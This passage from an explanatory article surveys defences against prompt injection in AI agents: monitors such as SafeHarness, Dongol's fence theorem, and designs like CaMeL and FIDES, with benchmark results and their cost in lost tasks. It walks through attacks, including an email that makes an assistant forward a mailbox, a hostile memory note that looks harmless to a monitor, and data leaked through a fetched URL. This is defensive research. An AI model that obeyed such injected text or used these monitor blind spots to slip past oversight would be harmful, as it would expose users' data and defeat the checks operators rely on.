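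A convincing lie can also fit the agent's task. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their judge would not reliably stop a fake invoice that looks genuine but contains the attacker's account number. The false refund claim in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument poses the same difficulty. This kind of monitor is better at detecting attacks that make the agent do something unrelated to its task than attacks that change a detail the user left to the agent.

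### When a hostile run looks like the harmless one

Suppose an attacker wrote the printer's email. In one version, the assistant makes a seventh call, which forwards the mailbox to an outside address. In the other, it makes the same six calls, but the note it saves contains an instruction for later sessions as well as the printer's name.

| Signal | Extra call forwards the mailbox | Same six calls, hostile note |
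|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | Unusual only if the assistant rarely forwards mail | No difference |
| Origin of the text | The outside address came from the email | The note came from the email, as it did in the harmless run |
| Writes that last | No difference | One new note, as before, with different content |
| Destinations | An unfamiliar recipient | No difference |
| Match with the task | Nobody asked for the mailbox to go anywhere | The note contains more than the user asked the assistant to remember |

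Several signals could reveal the first attack. The second is a staged attack, and a monitor that recorded only the tools, sources and destinations could not distinguish it from the harmless run. To detect the attack, a monitor would also have to read the note and compare it with what the user wanted the assistant to remember. If the monitor missed the difference, a check of the saved memory at the start of the next session could still find the instruction.

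Learning from past runs helps less with agents than with ordinary programs, because every new request can produce a new pattern of behaviour. Zavrak measured how much this can distort an evaluation. A detector that did not read the content of the calls had an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, but 0.640 on new tasks. It had partly learned which tools went with which task, which helped little when the tasks changed. Users would notice the same problem with Agent-Sentry, which would stop more than a third of their legitimate jobs when the tasks were unfamiliar.

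### Several layers together

SafeHarness combines several signals for agents, as BotHunter did for networks. It filters incoming text, checks each proposed tool call, limits which tools the agent may use, and saves copies of the agent's files and memory so that it can undo changes. Simple rules decide the clearest calls, and a language model judges the rest. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions caused a warning, every later call goes to the language model. A series of borderline actions can therefore lead to closer checks even if no single action would.

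Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks with simulated tools, both without an attack and under five kinds of attack. They used three designs of agent, each with DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes. These are the results with its reasoning mode off, averaged over all six conditions:

| Design of agent | Unsafe behaviour, no defences | Unsafe behaviour, SafeHarness | Tasks answered, no defences | Tasks answered, SafeHarness |
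|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 28.7% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent with a second model as critic | 45.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Agent that stores skills in memory | 62.0% | 39.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

The reductions are large, but they are poor evidence about detecting injected text. Many of the tasks are dangerous even without an attacker. Refusal is the right response to 63% of the 2,000 tasks in the full benchmark. The published attack success rate matches the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did anything unsafe, including harm that the original task called for.

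With no defences, the single agent behaved unsafely on 47.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it and 44.6% when the researchers put hostile text in its tool results. Because the attack did not raise the rate of unsafe behaviour, this rate cannot be used to tell whether SafeHarness stopped the attack. With the defences on, the two figures fell to 31.8% and 26.4%. Most of that improvement probably came from blocking dangerous work the agent would have attempted even without an attack.

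SafeHarness blocked 174 actions by the single agent during the 200 tasks without an attack, while two simpler defences blocked one and six. Many of the 174 blocks may have been correct, since many of the tasks called for refusal, but the count does not separate correct blocks from needless ones. An operator of an ordinary inbox assistant would need to know the number of needless blocks before turning the system on.

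The researchers also tried adding a safety policy to the agent's system prompt, with no monitor. For the single agent, this reduced unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 40.7%, almost half the reduction that SafeHarness achieved with all its layers.

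## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text

Filters and monitors have to recognise an attack before they can stop it. A designer can instead assume that the agent will eventually obey hostile text, and restrict what it can do once it has read any. If the inbox assistant loses the ability to send mail when it opens a stranger's message, that message cannot get it to forward the mailbox, however the attacker words it. But the assistant also can't send the mail its user wanted, so designers have to judge a restriction by how much useful work the agent can still do.

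### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that records only the steps a program has taken so far can't enforce some rules. The monitor can stop the program before its next step, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different data. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this must never happen". A program breaks such a rule at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation.

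In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor that enforces this rule needs only two states. It allows sending in the first state, switches to the second when the program first reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send. It doesn't need to evaluate the contents of files or messages.

A monitor cannot enforce a rule that every paying customer must eventually get the service, because the service could still come, so no run breaks the rule at a definite step. A monitor also cannot enforce a ban on revealing a secret, because whether a message reveals the secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. It can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages, which also stops harmless ones. For an agent, the ban must also cover fetching web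 pages, since the request itself can carry data.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Brijesh Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, proves what a rule like Schneider's achieves for agents. The proof needs a definition of a leak. Under the classical standard, noninterference, nothing an outsider receives may depend on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times would violate this standard even when it works as intended.

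Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Write D(A) for the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart from what agent A sends. In simplified form, an agent is relatively secure if

D(real agent) ⊆ D(reference agent)

so an injection lets the attacker distinguish nothing that the plan would not have let them distinguish anyway. If hostile text makes the calendar assistant send its user's free times, this adds no leak, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained them. If it makes the assistant send a password reset code, it does, because the reference agent never sends one.

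The definition can be too permissive. Suppose the plan is to tell a stranger whether their guess at a secret is right. For any two secrets, the answer to some guess would distinguish them, so an injection that sent the whole secret would still count as relatively secure. Dongol gives this example and defines a stricter version that excludes it.

The main result, the fence theorem, also meets the stricter version. A fence is a monitor that revokes tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If it revokes every tool that an injection can call, and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. In the proof, the real agent differs from the reference agent only in the calls that hostile text adds. It can't make those calls before it reads such text, and afterwards the monitor silently denies them all, so the attacker sees the same messages from both agents.

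In Dongol's example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, opens the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the URL. The reference agent never fetches anything, so if the real agent fetches the page, the injection caused the leak. With a fence, the agent loses its fetching tool when it opens the email, so the monitor denies the call. Alice still gets her summary because her task never involved fetching a page.

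The timing of the restriction matters. Here the plan itself asks the monitor to revoke the sending tool:

| Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|
| Revoke sending, then read the email | Nothing |
| Read the email, revoke sending, then read a secret | Whatever was already in the agent's memory |
| Read the email, read a secret, then revoke sending | The secret as well |

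The middle order can still be unsafe, even though the agent can't send anything by the time it reads the secret. Agents often hold private data from earlier work, and the model may follow instructions in the email before the restriction takes effect.

### What the fence theorem assumes

The theorem covers only agents that fix their plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. It doesn't cover the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call as it goes. A monitor can still revoke such an agent's tools, but without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare it with.

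The theorem also requires each injection to be a single tool call, because a planted program could leak data without making any call of its own by changing a value the agent was later going to send. When the model obeys an injection must not depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses, and the attacker must not see refused calls or learn anything from the timing of messages. The theorem covers only leaks, not hostile text that gets an agent to delete files without revealing anything.

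For staged attacks, the most important condition is that the monitor never restores the tools, but an assistant that handles one request after another needs them back at some point. Dongol proves that restoring them while an earlier email is still in the model's context can cause a leak. The delayed instructions in Szczepaniak and colleagues' experiments exploited a similar weakness, staying in the conversation until the user's next message triggered them. The monitor can safely restore the tools in a fresh session only if nothing the model kept from untrusted text carries over. An assistant with saved memory fails to meet this requirement whenever it loads a note that an outsider influenced.

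A monitor that denies every call is also relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can do just as little. Dongol therefore advises checking separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. Under a strict fence, the assistant could not complete the brochure task from the previous section. The first mailbox search returns subject lines written by outsiders, so the fence would then stop the assistant from fetching the quote, saving the note and emailing Maria.

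### Keeping the planner away from the text

An agent can keep more of its tools if the part that chooses the actions never reads the untrusted text. In their paper on design patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, and describe six ways of building agents that follow it:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
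|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
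| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another, without tools, reads the text | Corrupt a value that the planner passes along unread |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

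CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task. When the program needs information from an email, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. A separate layer runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each tool call against security policies. A policy might stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't authorised to read it.

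For the brochure task, the program would make the same six tool calls as before. The printer's email could falsify the total that Maria receives, but it could not add a step that forwards the mailbox. But the planner must write the program without seeing the email. If the program is written to read an attachment and the email contains a link instead, the program fails unless it has a branch for that case.

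FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner react to some of what it finds. FIDES labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions from then on.

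Both designs trust the system prompt and tool descriptions. If an operator installs a malicious skill and also trusts it, its instructions go straight to the planner. These designs therefore protect against text that arrives during the run, but the initial instructions still need inspecting.

### Security results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model. An ordinary agent with no policy checks carried out 152 injections. With checks, neither that agent nor FIDES carried out any, once the researchers had discounted a few cases that the benchmark misjudged. They measured the cost in completed tasks when nobody was attacking:

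| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks alone stopped the attacks, and the hidden variables let the agent complete some of the tasks it could not finish under the checks alone. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks, where the policies already permitted most of the necessary tools and GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so part of the shortfall comes from the model and should shrink as models improve.

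Only two attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). One was of a kind CaMeL wasn't meant to stop, and in the other the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models. Turning the policies off roughly doubled the number of completed runs but let some injections through.

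Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan never contained a tool that the attacker needed, so planning before reading was generally enough to protect the agent. Only the other 47 tested the tracking of data. Planning first failed when the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. Its planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file requested, and the attacker could use that program when the policies were off. The researchers also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could let a secret escape, and they attribute these partly to the lack of a formal proof that the tracking is sound.

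Two benchmarks from November 2026 found few successful attacks on CaMeL but even greater losses of useful work. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut the attack success rate on newly generated cases from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which looks for injected text and removes it, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept 90% of tasks. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), attacks on CaMeL succeeded less than 2% of the time, but it completed only about 13% of tasks even without attacks. The researchers wrote CaMeL's policies for this test themselves, and looser ones might have let it finish more.

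Plans also become much longer when an agent has to operate a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan for such tasks, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The planner has to prepare for many things that might appear on the screen because it can't see the screen before writing the plan.

CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents give one another work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the notifying agent, which treated the whole request as its user's and obeyed an instruction hidden in the text. On a wider set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the agents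 passed trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Using separate channels reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

### When the task depends on the text

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an agent cut off from outside text will also ignore text it should act on. If the head of department really has approved the travel refund, an isolated agent still won't pay it. This objection matters much more for some kinds of work than others. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It did in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

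Asking the user for approval can recover some of these tasks, provided that the user approves the right thing. Suppose the assistant may send one message each time Alice approves a reply. If she approves only the use of the sending tool, hostile text can make the assistant use her approval to send private data, and her own reply never goes out. If she approves the exact message, the assistant can send only that message. Dongol proves that approving the exact message is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the messages but not their timing, as long as the model does not keep following the injected instructions forever.

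Approvals take time, and people who see too many start to click without reading. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, so comparing a restricted agent with one that never asks makes the restriction look more burdensome than it is. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked every time needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks and FIDES 50%. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, completed 59%, because its planner takes the policies into account and tries to avoid breaking them.

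Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but this also endorses any instruction in it that the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop hostile ones, but did not test this on real users. *APPA* (2026) keeps approvals narrower. When its monitor blocks a call, it looks for a permitted way to continue, and any exception covers only that call.

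Narrower tools can avoid some questions. A quarantined model could read an email and answer only yes or no to whether it asks for a meeting. A policy could let the planner act on that answer, since a single bit leaves little room for an injection. FIDES supports such answers, though Costa and colleagues did not use them in their tests. In the brochure task, a tool that could send only a number, and only to a colleague, would let the assistant give Maria the total. A memory tool that could save only a name from the contact list could not store the hostile note that looked so much like a harmless one. Such tools make an agent less general, because someone has to design them for each kind of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

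False information remains a problem even with these measures. Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets its planner endorse untrusted data, and it completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies on. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked both payments, but also genuine ones. Asking the user to approve the exact payment would show them the account number, but they would notice a wrong one only if they knew the right one.
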